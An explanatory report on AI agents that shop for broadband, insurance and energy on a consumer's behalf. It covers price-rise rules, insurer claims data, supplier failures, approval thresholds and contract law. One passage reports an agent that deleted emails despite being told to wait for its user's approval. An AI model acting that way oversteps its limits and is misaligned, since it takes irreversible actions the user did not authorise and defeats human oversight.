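Until January 2025, the price of many British telecoms contracts rose each year by inflation plus a fixed percentage, so nobody could calculate the full cost in advance. The pounds-and-pence rule made this possible by requiring providers to state price rises as cash amounts. It didn't limit the size of the rises, and many providers replaced the formula with the same flat increase for every package.

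A flat price rise is proportionally larger on cheaper packages. ISPreview's *Ofcom’s Mid-Contract Pricing Policy Resulted in Higher UK Broadband Prices* (2026) describes a study of 47,000 tariffs by the consumer site MoneySavingExpert. About three in four customers faced a bigger rise than they would have under the old formula. An £18 broadband package rose by 22%, compared with 7.1% under the formula, while a £34.99 package rose by 11% instead of 7.3%.

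The study compares the rises but treats the starting prices as fixed. If providers now set lower starting prices because they know they can add £4 in the spring, some customers may pay no more over the whole contract. Broadband rises for 2026 ranged from £2 to £4 a month. ISPreview reports that Ofcom thinks it is too early to judge the effect on bills and will publish a full assessment in 2027.

An agent can include an announced price rise in the total, as with Provider A, but not an unannounced one. MoneySavingExpert (2025) reported that in October 2025 O2 told existing mobile customers their next annual rise would be £2.50 a month instead of the £1.80 in their contracts. Ofcom (2025) said the decision went "against the spirit of our rules", but O2 hadn't broken them. The UK Government then obtained a voluntary charter under which customers will pay the price they signed up to, including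 any stated rise. Providers can make exceptions only for unforeseeable outside events that materially affect their costs.

A customer can normally leave without an exit fee if her provider changes the terms to her disadvantage and she acts within a short period. An agent can use that period to get her out of an expensive contract, but only if it keeps watching for notices of such changes after comparing prices at signing.

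### Charging loyal customers more

Insurers used to attract new customers with a low first-year premium and raise it at each renewal, relying on people not to check. The trade called this price walking. It was a teaser rate with no published price for later years, so an agent comparing first-year premiums had no figure for those years to put in its formula.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, banned the practice for home and motor insurance from January 2022. An insurer can't quote an existing customer more at renewal than it would charge an equivalent new customer who bought through the same channel. The authority also required insurers to make it easier to cancel automatic renewal.

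The ban removes the penalty for staying with one insurer, but it doesn't guarantee a good price. If the new-customer premium rises from £250 to £310, the renewal premium can rise to £310 too, while a rival may charge £270. An agent can assume that a home or motor insurer will price next year's renewal as it would for a new customer, but the agent should still compare the whole market at each renewal. The ban doesn't cover travel or pet insurance.

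Energy and broadband customers in Britain can still pay more if they let a fixed deal run out. A household whose fixed energy tariff ends usually moves to its supplier's standard variable tariff, which it can leave at any time. A regulator caps the price of that tariff, but there is no similar cap on the £45 in our broadband example.

### What happened to automatic switching services

British households could hand over their energy switching well before language models could do it. Services such as Flipper and Look After My Bills took a household's details and permission to act, checked the market regularly, and moved the household to a cheaper tariff when they found one. Flipper charged customers a yearly fee, while Look After My Bills earned commission from suppliers, which gave it a reason to favour those that paid. Either kind of service could switch people who meant to leave an expensive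 default tariff but would not have got round to it.

The switching services depended on cheaper tariffs being available. In the second half of 2021, wholesale gas prices rose so sharply that new fixed deals cost more than the capped default tariff, and many suppliers failed. Doing nothing became the cheapest choice for most households. The services largely stopped switching people, and some closed.

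The cap protected customers whose deals expired, because they moved to the cheapest tariff available. A broadband customer whose agent stopped working at month 12 would start paying £45 and might not notice for months. Anyone who had chosen a teaser rate expecting the agent to switch them would have been better off with the flat price.

### What an agent must guarantee before it counts on a switch

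An agent that reliably remembers dates may help overcome inertia, and the simulated car-hire assistants cancelled almost every add-on when they could do so online. But those assistants only had to act within a single rental. Our customer's agent has to act a year after signing, so it should count on switching only if it can show that it will still be able to switch then.

The agent's authority has to last until the switch is due. An agent that needs approval for every purchase, as Meta's Muse does, depends on the customer answering a message a year later. She could instead give a limited standing instruction when she signs, for example to move her at month 12 to any contract of at least the same speed that costs no more than £30 a month. She must be able to withdraw the instruction, and the agent should warn her that the teaser may then become the more expensive deal.

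The reminder should be stored outside the agent's own memory, such as in the customer's calendar. It should come about six weeks before the price changes, which leaves time to compare offers and book an engineer. The provider's end-of-contract notice is a useful backup, but it arrives a year too late if the price of a 24-month contract jumps halfway through.

The agent also needs working access to her email, her account and a way of paying, and the contract must let the agent cancel by itself. If a gym accepts cancellations only by letter, for example, someone has to post the letter.

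Finally, the customer needs a plan in case the operator closes the service, withdraws the feature or loses her permission. The agent should give her a short record on the day it signs, listing the date, the price before and after, the exit terms and the steps for leaving. The operator should promise to warn her of a shutdown early enough for her to act. Neither measure guarantees that she will switch, because she may ignore the record just as she would have ignored the provider's notice.

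Suppose that authority, the reminder, access, the service itself and the availability of a £28 deal each have a 90% chance of lasting the year. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them last is 0.9⁵, or 59%, just below the 62% needed for the teaser to be worth taking. At 95% each, the chance is 77%, which is enough.

An operator with enough customers can measure this by recording how many promised switches its agent completed on time. Until a new operator has such a record, its agent should use the customer's own history of switching, or assume that she will stay if there is none. The operator could also promise to refund the £17 for every month that its agent is late. That would move the cost of delay from the customer to the company that controls the agent, as long as that company stays in business.

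## Judging service quality, cover and the risk that the supplier fails

An agent can look up an exit fee in the contract, but no contract states how long the provider takes to answer the phone or how willingly an insurer pays claims, and customers may not find out for years. In 2024 British consumers held about 22 million home insurance policies and made almost 900,000 claims, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's reply to the consumer group Which?, *Response to Which?’s super-complaint* (2025). That is about one claim for every 24 policies, so many people renew for a decade without learning how their insurer treats a claim.

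Reading the policy closely solves only part of this problem. Home insurers all exclude wear and tear, for example, but they apply the exclusion differently. When an old pipe bursts inside a wall, one insurer may pay while another refuses because of the pipe's age. James Daley, who runs the consumer research firm Fairer Finance, gave this example to a House of Lords inquiry in June and added that many of these distinctions are in claims manuals that only the insurer can see (Financial Services Regulation Committee, *The regulation of the consumer insurance market*, transcript, 2026).

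Cover varies in value between customers much more than a £20 fee does. Cover for a missed connection is worth nothing to someone on a direct flight, but if a traveller has to change planes, it could save them the price of a new ticket.

### How insurers hollow out cover

Hollowing out means cutting cover or service to sell a product at a lower headline price. The FCA's *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* (2014) reviewed 14 sites that handled more than 90% of the consumer insurance sold through comparison sites. It found that the sites displayed price more prominently than anything else and that many customers bought the cheapest policy. Some believed that cover was much the same at every price. Insurers were removing features from their basic policies to rank higher. The FCA had also seen hollowing out elsewhere in the insurance market, but thought the sites' focus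 on price made it worse.

Some sites also showed a green tick beside a feature that cost extra or was not in the policy. The excess on the results page often applied only to certain claims, so a household with a water leak could face a larger one. The FCA now labels this review historical.

Daley told the Lords that hollowing out has continued. He said an insurer has to be among the five cheapest brands to sell through a comparison site, and that insurers stay there by cutting cover and raising excesses and administration charges.

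He also described a side effect of the 2022 ban on charging loyal customers more. Insurers began to sell several versions of the same policy, which let them offer a cheaper one to anyone who complained about a renewal price. The most basic "essentials" policies may leave out windscreens, lost keys or a courtesy car, and each insurer leaves out different things. Windscreens have become more expensive to repair because many now contain electronics.

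A policy's definitions can narrow its cover even when its list of features stays the same. Some home policies cover storm damage only if the weather meets a technical test, such as a wind speed of 55 miles an hour. A household that loses its roof in a storm can have its claim refused because the local weather station recorded only 50. Alastair Reed of Which? told the same hearing that, according to the FCA, insurers had accepted just one in three storm claims.

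The brokers' trade association also thinks comparison sites lead insurers to "strip out cover", as Thomas (2026) reported in *Comparison sites dominant channel but AI ‘climbing up the charts’*. But neither the association nor Daley is neutral, because brokers compete with those sites and Daley's firm publishes ratings that compete with the ones the sites use.

Insurers reply that they pay most claims. In Insurance Business' *UK insurers face rare super-complaint over "broken" home and travel markets*, the Association of British Insurers (ABI) points to £1.7 billion paid on more than 300,000 home claims in the first half of 2025. The ABI argues that firms are already acting on the FCA's recommendations and need time to finish. According to Insurance Business' *Consumer group calls for crackdown on home and travel insurers*, the insurer Admiral said it pays every eligible claim and that many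 of the claims it rejects are for events its policies don't cover.

Admiral's answer may well be true, but it doesn't address hollowing out. An insurer that narrows its cover can pay every eligible claim and still leave more of its customers without a payout.

The Digital Comparison Association says in its *Written Evidence (CIM0037)* that comparison sites help customers understand what they are buying. Moneysupermarket's chief executive told the Lords that insurers use the sites because they are a relatively cheap way to find customers (Simons, 2026, *Moneysupermarket says PCWs are ‘cost-effective’ as Timpson questions value for consumers*). Lower selling costs can mean lower premiums. But a site earns commission whichever policy the customer buys, and Daley said that every extra question about customers' needs makes them more likely to give up before buying anything.

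### What the claims figures measure

Which? made its complaint in September 2025. Which?'s *Addressing poor consumer outcomes in home and travel insurance* argues that insurers routinely treat claimants poorly and often reject their claims. The FCA publishes the share of claims that insurers accept:

| Type of insurance | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 99% | 99% |
| Travel, annual European | 78% | 86% |
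| Travel, single trip | 76% | 80% |
| Home, buildings and contents | 76% | 71% |
| Home, buildings only | 68% | 63% |

The averages hide large differences between home insurers, whose acceptance rates ranged from 50–55% to 95–100%. Some of that range comes from how insurers count claims. If a customer reports a loss that her policy doesn't cover, the FCA counts that as a declined claim. Daley said some firms log every such enquiry, while others count only people who complete a claim form. The FCA accepts that reporting is inconsistent and has made some firms resubmit their figures.

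Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of hollowing out. Daley said that essentials policies spread fastest in car insurance, yet motor insurers accepted 99% of claims throughout. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that customers got enough money either. The FCA secured £200 million, or about £740 each, for 270,000 motorists whose insurers had paid too little for stolen or written-off cars, though those claims presumably counted as accepted.

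There is good evidence that home insurers reject many claims and that some reject far more than others. The case against comparison sites is weaker. Daley and Reed gave convincing examples of missing cover but did not measure how much cover the average policy has lost. The FCA has little data on how claim outcomes differ between sales channels, and says the causal link between sales processes and claims is unclear. It promised to analyse that link, opened two enforcement investigations, and asked 13 of the 15 home insurers it had reviewed to re-examine their handling of storm claims, cash settlements or both.

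That hasn't satisfied its critics. In September 2026 an FCA director told a House of Lords committee that the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes, has "teeth" (Kenning, 2026, *FCA defends Consumer Duty to House of Lords Committee*). The committee nevertheless urged the FCA in October to go "further and faster" (Simms, 2026, *Lords Committee demands FCA goes further and faster on home, travel insurance*). Which? was still calling for urgent reform in November (Concha, 2026, *Which? asks if the FCA will finally deliver insurance reform*).

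### Why reviews and star ratings mislead

Most insurers have high scores on the review site Trustpilot. Daley says this is because most reviewers have never made a claim and wrote their review about five minutes after buying the policy.

Suppose 1,000 customers review an insurer and 40 of them have made a claim. Those whose claims the insurer refused give one star, and everyone else gives five. An insurer that refuses half of its claims averages 4.92 stars, and one that refuses a tenth averages 4.98. A site that rounds to one decimal place would show 4.9 and 5.0. Angry customers may be more likely to write reviews, which would widen the gap, but an insurer can narrow it by inviting every new customer to leave a review.

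General surveys have a similar weakness. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 92% of people with combined buildings and contents insurance said they understood their cover very or fairly well, and they rated their insurers 7.6 out of 10 on average. Credit card companies scored 7.4.

Expert star ratings avoid the problem of uninformed reviewers, but sellers can design products around them. The ratings firm Defaqto scores policies on how comprehensive they are, and many comparison sites have shown its stars. Daley told the Lords that insurers game the system, so a great many policies have five stars even as cover gets worse. For example, if a policy earns a point for including a courtesy car, however long the customer can keep it, an insurer can cut the loan from 21 days to seven without losing the point. Texas electricity suppliers did something similar when they designed plans for customers using exactly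 1,000 kWh.

Compare the Market, by far the biggest comparison site according to Daley, has replaced Defaqto's car and home insurance ratings with its own, which give far fewer policies five stars. That makes the stars more informative for now, though insurers can study the new criteria too. An agent should read the underlying features and score them for its own customer, because a traveller with a heart condition needs a different five-star policy from one with a single suitcase.

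Figures on what happens after a claim are harder to manipulate, because the surest way to improve them is to treat claimants better. Each has a loophole, however:

| Measure | How an insurer could improve it without treating customers better |
|---|---|
| Claims accepted | Talk callers out of claiming; settle for too little |
| Complaints | Make complaining difficult |
| Complaints upheld by the ombudsman | Settle the strongest cases before a ruling |
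| Satisfaction after a claim | Choose which customers to survey |
| Share of premiums paid out | Hard to improve without paying more or charging less |

An agent should use several of these measures together. An insurer that discourages callers from claiming may raise its acceptance rate, but it will probably attract more complaints. The FCA looks for problem insurers by comparing claims data with complaints to the firm and to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

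The share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims can reveal a bad product that reviews miss. In 2024, home insurers paid out roughly 45p for every £1 of premiums, and travel insurers about a third. In 2022, insurers paid out only 6p per £1 on guaranteed asset protection, which tops up the payout on a written-off car, while sellers sometimes took up to 70p in commission. The FCA had insurers suspend sales of this cover until they could show fair value. The payout share rises in a stormy year, so it is more useful for spotting terrible products than for choosing between two decent ones.

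All these figures are less useful for small brands. Fairer Finance polls 10,000 people every six months but gets a reliable claims score for only about a third of the brands on sale. The FCA's claims data covers underwriters or whole groups rather than brands, and one brand may use several underwriters. An agent therefore needs to find the underwriter's name in the policy documents.

An agent can avoid overreacting to small samples by adding imaginary claims to each insurer's record, accepted at the market-average rate. Suppose a new home insurer has accepted nine of its ten claims, and the market average is 71%. Adding 50 average claims gives an estimate of (9 + 35.5) ÷ 60, or 74%. An insurer that has accepted 900 of 1,000 claims gets an estimate of 89%. The number 50 is a judgement, and the agent's operator should adjust it after learning more about how much insurers' true acceptance rates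 differ.

Reed suggested requiring every insurer to send customers an independent survey after resolving a claim. Operators of comparison agents could start sooner by asking their own customers what happened when they claimed.

### Three ways to put quality into the ranking

A minimum standard rules out any offer below a set quality, and it works best for features that the agent can verify in the documents. Daley's example is travel insurance that doesn't pay enough to fly a body home. Few travellers would think to compare policies on this, so competition on it helps nobody. He wants regulators to require enough cover for this and let insurers compete on the rest.

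Reed was more cautious, because compulsory cover makes insurance less affordable and the limits need constant updating. Lord Lilley, a member of the committee, objected that he didn't want to insure the contents of his freezer. An agent can avoid both difficulties by setting minimums for each customer separately. But it can't set a minimum for something it can't observe, such as how fairly an insurer interprets "wear and tear".

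When a customer experiences a quality regularly, the agent can put a money value on each unit of it. If one broadband provider keeps callers waiting 40 minutes longer than another, and the customer calls twice a year, she would wait an extra 80 minutes a year with that provider. At £15 an hour, that time is worth £20. The agent can add £20 to that provider's yearly price, as long as the £15 came from the customer and not from the language model.

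For a quality that matters only when something goes wrong, the agent can calculate an expected loss:

expected cost = premium + chance of a claim × (chance of payment × excess + chance of refusal × loss)

Suppose a homeowner has a 4% chance of suffering £5,000 of damage this year. Insurer X charges £250 with a £500 excess and would refuse 35% of such claims. Insurer Y charges £300 with a £250 excess and would refuse 10%.

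| | Insurer X | Insurer Y | No insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | £250 | £300 | £0 |
| Expected excess | £13 | £9 | £0 |
| Expected loss without a payout | £70 | £20 | £200 |
| Expected cost | £333 | £329 | £200 |
| Expected cost with unpaid losses counted double | £403 | £349 | £400 |

An agent that counted only the premium and the excess would find X about £40 cheaper. If it also counted the chance of a refused claim, it would find Y £4 cheaper. Comparison sites display the excess, which accounts for only £4 of the difference between the two insurers, but not the chance of refusal, which accounts for £50.

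The expected cost also favours having no insurance at all, which shows a limit of this method. People buy insurance because losing £5,000 at once hurts them more than paying £200 a year for 25 years. The agent can allow for this by giving large losses extra weight. If the customer counts an unpaid £5,000 loss as twice as bad, Y becomes the best choice at £349, and X is slightly worse than no insurance. X and Y should both have to cover a full rebuild before the agent compares them, just as a travel policy should have to include medical cover.

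The result depends on the refusal rate. If X would refuse only 20% of this customer's claims, its expected cost falls to £306, which is £23 less than Y's, before any extra weight for large losses. X's published acceptance rate might be low because it logs every enquiry, or because many of its customers own old houses with neglected roofs. The agent should therefore try a range of refusal rates. If the ranking changes within that range, it should tell the customer that the evidence doesn't show which policy is better. It can also reduce her chance of a refusal by telling her what maintenance the policy requires.

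### When a cheap energy supplier fails

The same methods apply to the risk that a supplier goes out of business. Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 British energy suppliers failed, affecting nearly four million households, according to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022). Wholesale gas prices had risen nearly sixfold between February and December 2021. Suppliers had promised fixed prices to some customers, and a price cap limited what they could charge most of the others.

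Even before prices rose, many of these companies had little cash and relied on their customers' credit balances to pay for day-to-day operations. A household that pays £100 a month all year, but uses only £60 of energy a month from April to September, has lent its supplier £240 by the start of October. A supplier with 100,000 such customers has £24 million of interest-free money, but it must spend that money on energy in the winter.

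Ofgem, the energy regulator, encouraged new suppliers in order to increase competition. Before 2019 it didn't examine applicants' finances in detail, and it never formally refused a licence. Citizens Advice's *Market Meltdown* blames Ofgem for letting unfit companies trade "with little penalty". The National Audit Office thinks many suppliers would have failed even without the price cap, because they were so short of money.

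Customers kept their energy supply, apart from fewer than 100 households with prepayment meters who reported being cut off. They also kept their credit balances, though refunds could be slow. But they lost their fixed tariffs, and Citizens Advice estimated that this cost the average customer about £30 a month for the rest of the original contract. Some also lost debt repayment plans or couldn't get a faulty meter fixed.

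Everyone else paid most of the cost. Ofgem moved about 2.4 million customers of failed suppliers to new ones, which had to buy extra energy at prices above the cap and recovered the difference through a levy on household bills. In June 2022 the National Audit Office reported a best estimate of £2.7 billion, or about £94 per customer across the country. That excludes Bulb, a supplier with 1.6 million customers that the government paid £0.9 billion to keep running in 2021–22. Cheaper bills in earlier years probably offset some of the cost, but mainly for people who had switched often.

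An agent working for one customer may have little reason to avoid a fragile supplier. Suppose one charges £60 a year less than a sound supplier and has a 10% chance of failing halfway through a 12-month contract. If it failed, the customer would lose £180 through higher prices and perhaps £40 worth of inconvenience. Her expected loss is therefore £22, which leaves her £38 better off on average with the fragile supplier.

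The levy passes the cost of a supplier's failure on to other households. A total of £2.7 billion for 2.4 million transferred customers is £1,125 each, so a 10% chance of failure imposes an expected cost on other households of about £112 per customer transferred. Failures in calmer times should cost much less. But an agent that moved millions of people to fragile suppliers would raise bills for everyone, including its own customers.

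Regulators can prevent this more easily than agents can. Ofgem now requires suppliers to hold minimum capital and can order them to keep customers' credit balances separate. A 2025 rule also makes the levy costs a debt of the failed supplier. Previously, the failed company's creditors could benefit from its contracts to buy cheap gas while the new supplier paid the full market price.

Suppliers still fail occasionally. Energy Live News' *Rebel Energy collapses and Ofgem steps in* reports that Rebel had about 80,000 household customers when it stopped trading. Sledge's *British Gas takes on 23,700 customers* (2025) reports that Tomato Energy followed in November 2025, with 15,300 household accounts, 8,400 business accounts and more than £3 million in unpaid debts.

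Ofgem's *Appointment of British Gas Trading Limited as Supplier of Last Resort* (2026) says that British Gas agreed to honour the credit balances of Tomato Energy's customers, including refunds owed to people who had already left, and to charge households less than the price cap. Customers could also leave British Gas without an exit fee. People with unresolved complaints did worse. The Energy Ombudsman's *Tomato Energy* (2025) told them that Tomato could no longer carry out any remedy and their cases had to close.

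A fixed tariff from a weak supplier is also worth less than it seems, because the supplier is most likely to fail when energy prices jump, which is when the customer needs the fixed price. The agent should value the fixed price less to reflect that risk.

In Tomato's case, an agent could have found public warnings before the supplier failed. Ofgem published an order against the company in April 2025 over concerns that included its finances, confirmed the order in July and proposed a £1.5 million fine in October. An agent that rejected any supplier with an open order of this kind would have avoided Tomato for the seven months before it failed. The same rule would have excluded few of the suppliers that failed in 2021, because Ofgem wasn't then monitoring suppliers' finances closely enough to issue many warnings.

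## When the agent should sign, ask or decline

An agent that has ranked the offers can sign for the best one, ask the customer to approve it, or decline it. Asking about every offer wastes her attention, but an agent that never asks will sometimes commit her to a contract she would have refused. The right choice depends on how much better the best offer is than the next one, how much it would cost to cancel, and what the customer has authorised.

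The lead is the whole-contract cost of the next-best offer minus that of the best one. To calculate it, the agent should assume the worst plausible values for the best offer's unknown terms and the best plausible values for the other offers' unknown terms. If the lead is still positive, the missing terms are unlikely to change the ranking.

The cost of undoing a contract is what the customer would lose by getting out of it after noticing a mistake. Authority is what she has told the agent it may do, and asking it to find a deal doesn't give it permission to sign one.

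- Decline an offer if it costs more than doing nothing or breaks a hard limit. Also decline it if an unknown term might break a hard limit and the seller won't settle the question.
- Sign if she has authorised this kind of contract, the lead is positive, and the chance that she would object × the cost of undoing it is less than her effort in reading a request.
- Ask in every other case.

An operator can estimate the chance that a customer will object from how often customers reject similar proposals or cancel soon afterwards. Suppose that chance is 5%, and the customer would pay £2 to avoid reading a request. The agent can then sign without asking if undoing the contract would cost less than £40.

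### Three contracts

Suppose a customer has told her agent to move her to any rolling monthly mobile plan with enough data for up to £12 a month. The best plan costs £8 a month and the next best £10, so the cheaper one saves her £24 a year. The terms of the £8 plan don't give the charge for using the phone in France, where she spends a week each year. The £10 plan includes France, and no other provider charges more than £2 a day there. Even at that rate, the missing charge would add £14 and leave her a saving of £10. If she dislikes the plan, she can leave after paying one more £8 bill. The agent should sign and tell her afterwards.

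Provider D's two-year broadband contract also leads by £10, but it needs a different decision. D's exit fee is missing, and the customer has a one in five chance of moving after 14 months. Assuming the worst fee, D's expected cost is £514, compared with £524 for Provider C and £594 for Provider B. But if she found a problem after two months, leaving D could cost as much as the 22 remaining payments, or £462. A 5% chance of losing £462 is an expected loss of about £23, far more than the £2 of effort involved in asking her, so the agent should ask.

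If she has set a hard limit of £50 on exit fees, the agent should drop D unless D confirms in writing that its fee is within the limit. Provider C's fee is over the limit, which leaves B.

Suppose a traveller has authorised any policy up to £80 that includes medical cover. The cheapest costs £45 but excludes "any condition under investigation", and she is waiting for the result of a routine scan. A £60 policy explicitly covers people awaiting results. If the exclusion applies to her and she has a 1% chance of a related £20,000 hospital bill, the cheaper policy saves £15 but adds an expected loss of £200. She can't undo the choice once she is ill.

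The agent should ask the insurer, not the traveller, what the exclusion means, because only the insurer knows how it applies the clause. If the insurer doesn't give a clear written answer, the agent should decline the £45 policy. It can then offer the traveller the £60 policy and have her check the medical answers herself.

Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term in a consumer contract could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. But she might still have to pay the hospital first and argue with the insurer afterwards.

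If the insurer's chatbot answers the question, the agent should save the conversation. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

### What an approval request should show

The request should let the customer judge the contract without opening it. For Provider D, it might look like this:

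| Item | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Cost over two years | £514; the next cheapest is Provider C at £528 |
| Cost if you move after 14 months | Between £304 and £514; Provider B would cost £378 |
| After two years | £36 a month unless you switch |
| Main gaps | D hasn't stated its exit fee; it promises 80 Mbps, not the advertised 100 |
| Not checked | How quickly D answers the phone; two providers whose sites blocked the agent |
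| How the agent ranked the offers | By expected total cost, from 18 offers; no commission from any provider |
| Free cancellation | Within 14 days, though you pay for any service used |

The last few rows would also help a British operator meet its legal duties. The CMA's guidance includes the example of a deal comparison service whose AI agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends "the cheapest matching deals". Its results should be accurate and match the search criteria. The service should disclose how much of the market it looked at, what data it searched, any limits on the results, how it ranks offers and any links with suppliers. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's answers and customers' complaints.

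The CMA asks for a transparent ranking, which isn't necessarily a good one, so an agent that put Provider A first at £23 a month could largely comply by stating that it ranked offers by monthly price. Failing to mention A's April price rises would be harder to defend, because the guidance also warns businesses against misleading customers by omission.

Even a clear request is useless if the customer approves it unread, and frequent requests make that more likely. Suppose an agent sends a customer 100 requests a year, two of which contain a £20 mistake that she would catch by reading. Reading each request takes her a minute, which she values at £1. But it saves her an average of 2% × £20 = 40p, so she would be sensible to approve them all without looking. If the agent instead handles 90 safe purchases itself and asks about the other ten, including both mistakes, reading each request saves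 her an average of 20% × £20 = £4.

This calculation does not measure how shoppers behave, and it assumes that the agent can tell which purchases are risky. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to detect errors, and suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of a paper from British regulators, also calls for clear thresholds and for human involvement that is more than "rubber-stamping". The £40 limit is one such threshold.

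When Meta launched Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) advised people to check an agent's approval settings regularly and noted that they can start with the most limited mode. Starting there is sensible for the first few weeks, but a customer who never changes the setting may get 100 approval requests a year and stop reading them.

The agent also must not be able to skip the approval step. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. For purchases, a payment system that releases no money until the customer approves is safer than telling the model to wait.

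### When the contract binds the customer

Under English law, an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be a party to a contract. Pinsent Masons' *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce* explains that contracts made through one must therefore rely on the ordinary law of agency. The contract binds the customer if she gave the agent permission (actual authority) or led the seller to believe it had permission (apparent authority).

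Suppose she allows her agent to spend £30 a month and it signs a £40 contract. The agent had no actual authority to sign. But if she had given it her login and payment card, the seller could argue that she made it look authorised, since the seller couldn't have known about the limit. A court might also treat the software as her tool, in which case a private limit would probably help her even less. An agent can reduce this risk by sending the seller its spending limit with the order.

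American law is more explicit. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no person knew what it had done or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. So an American customer probably can't escape an exit fee just because only her agent saw it. The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's software, but it isn't clear that this covers mistakes by their own software.

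An agent may need the seller's permission as well as the customer's. The payments news site PYMNTS reports that a US court blocked an agent from using Amazon for its users because Amazon hadn't authorised it. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Pinsent Masons add that many websites' terms restrict automated access and could unintentionally invalidate an agent's purchase. The agent should therefore check whether the seller accepts orders from software before it relies on a contract.

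### Whether telling the agent counts as telling the customer

British sellers must give consumers certain information before a purchase, such as their cancellation rights. Under ordinary agency law, what an agent learns while doing its job usually counts as known to the person it works for. By that logic, a seller that shows the terms to an AI agent has shown them to the customer.

Pinsent Masons think this is probably not enough under consumer law, because the consumer herself has to understand the information when she makes the contract. They suggest that sellers require the agent to send back her confirmation. This would protect sellers, but it would give her another screen to approve unread. A better approach is to put the seller's key information in the agent's own request, so she only has to read one page.

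Sellers have a strong reason to settle whether telling an agent counts as telling the consumer. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, if a seller fails to tell a consumer about her right to cancel, she can have up to an extra year to use it. If telling the agent doesn't count, customers whose agents never passed the information on might have that extra year.

### How cooling-off rights help

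The 2013 Regulations let British consumers cancel most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. For a service such as broadband, the period runs from the day after the contract is made. A customer who asked for the service to start early can still cancel, but she has to pay for what she used.

The agent should use those 14 days to check its work. Provider D's confirmation email might show £24 a month because the agent failed to untick the £3 security software. Keeping the software would raise the two-year cost from £514 to £586, more than C's £528. The agent can have the software removed. It can also cancel and sign with C, if it has authority to cancel and the customer won't be left without a connection.

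Cooling-off rights help much less with mistakes the customer notices later. Provider A's first price rise comes in April, three months after she signs, and she may not learn about a gap in her insurance until she claims. The agent should therefore estimate how much it would cost to undo a contract at the time she is likely to notice a problem. For D, that might be £462 after two months, compared with almost nothing in the first week.

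Some purchases have no cooling-off period. The Regulations give no right to change your mind about a train ticket, a flight, or a hotel room or hire car booked for particular dates. Most British insurance has a separate 14-day right to cancel, but travel policies lasting less than a month don't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at home or at temporary premises, but not sales made entirely online. American customers therefore depend mostly on state law and the seller's policy, so their agents should more often ask before signing.

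### Who pays for a mistake

If a seller misleads the agent or uses an unfair term, the customer's complaint is against the seller. Pinsent Masons say British retailers remain responsible for complying with consumer law even when an AI agent causes the problem, for instance by failing to identify extra fees.

If the agent ignores her instructions, she has a better case against its operator. The CMA's household-agent case study lists clear liability for acting outside a customer's instructions as a safeguard. This is a recommendation for service design, so the operator's terms still matter. She may also be able to challenge the payment, since Pinsent Masons note that a payment counts as authorised only if the payer gave informed consent. But getting the first month's money back might not end a two-year contract.

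The hardest case is one in which a loyal and accurate agent chose Provider A over Provider B. That choice costs our first customer £24 if she stays for two years and £188 if she moves. She will probably bear the loss, because the agent did what she asked and A disclosed its terms.

Her best argument may be that the operator was careless. The Consumer Rights Act requires a business that supplies a service under a consumer contract to use reasonable care and skill. A competent comparison service would surely count price rises printed in the offer, so she has a decent claim for the £24. The £188 is harder to claim because she never mentioned that she might move. She could reply that a competent service would have asked her, or at least shown her the exit fee. If the service was free, the operator might also dispute that it had a contract with her.

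It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake, because one company may provide the model, another may build the system and a third may offer it to customers. The law firm Ashurst calls this the "many hands" problem. The agent should save its instructions, the seller's documents, the approval screen and a log of its actions where the customer can get them. Without those records, she may be unable to show whether the agent misread the exit fee or the seller changed it later.

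Regulators can also take action against the operator. According to the CMA's guidance, a business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and made to compensate customers. For agents that handle insurance and other financial products, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets separate expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

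### Whether agents need a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat companies that develop or deploy agents as fiduciaries, at least in high-stakes areas such as finance and health care. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The companies would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* also draws a comparison with estate agents and lawyers, who have a duty to serve their clients.

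Genasci Smith and colleagues mainly argue that disclosure doesn't work well for agents. A customer can discount a salesman's advice if she knows he earns commission, but she can't see the offers an agent left out or how it chose between the rest. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent. Amazon has an incentive to steer customers towards its advertising partners, and it doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

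They also find existing American enforcement too narrow. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases they cite from 2024 concerned false marketing claims, such as a company exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. An agent that quietly favours sellers who pay commission might never make a false claim.

In June 2026, Senator Warner's office (2026) circulated a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require agents with access to sensitive data and accounts to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". It would also set up an FTC register of trusted providers and prohibit conduct that benefits a provider but harms the user. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

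British regulators mostly think existing law is enough to start with. *Agentic AI and consumers* argues that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation, and that an agent that steers or misleads people against their economic interests is probably already breaking the law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA, the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator. Its joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will coordinate as more people use them.

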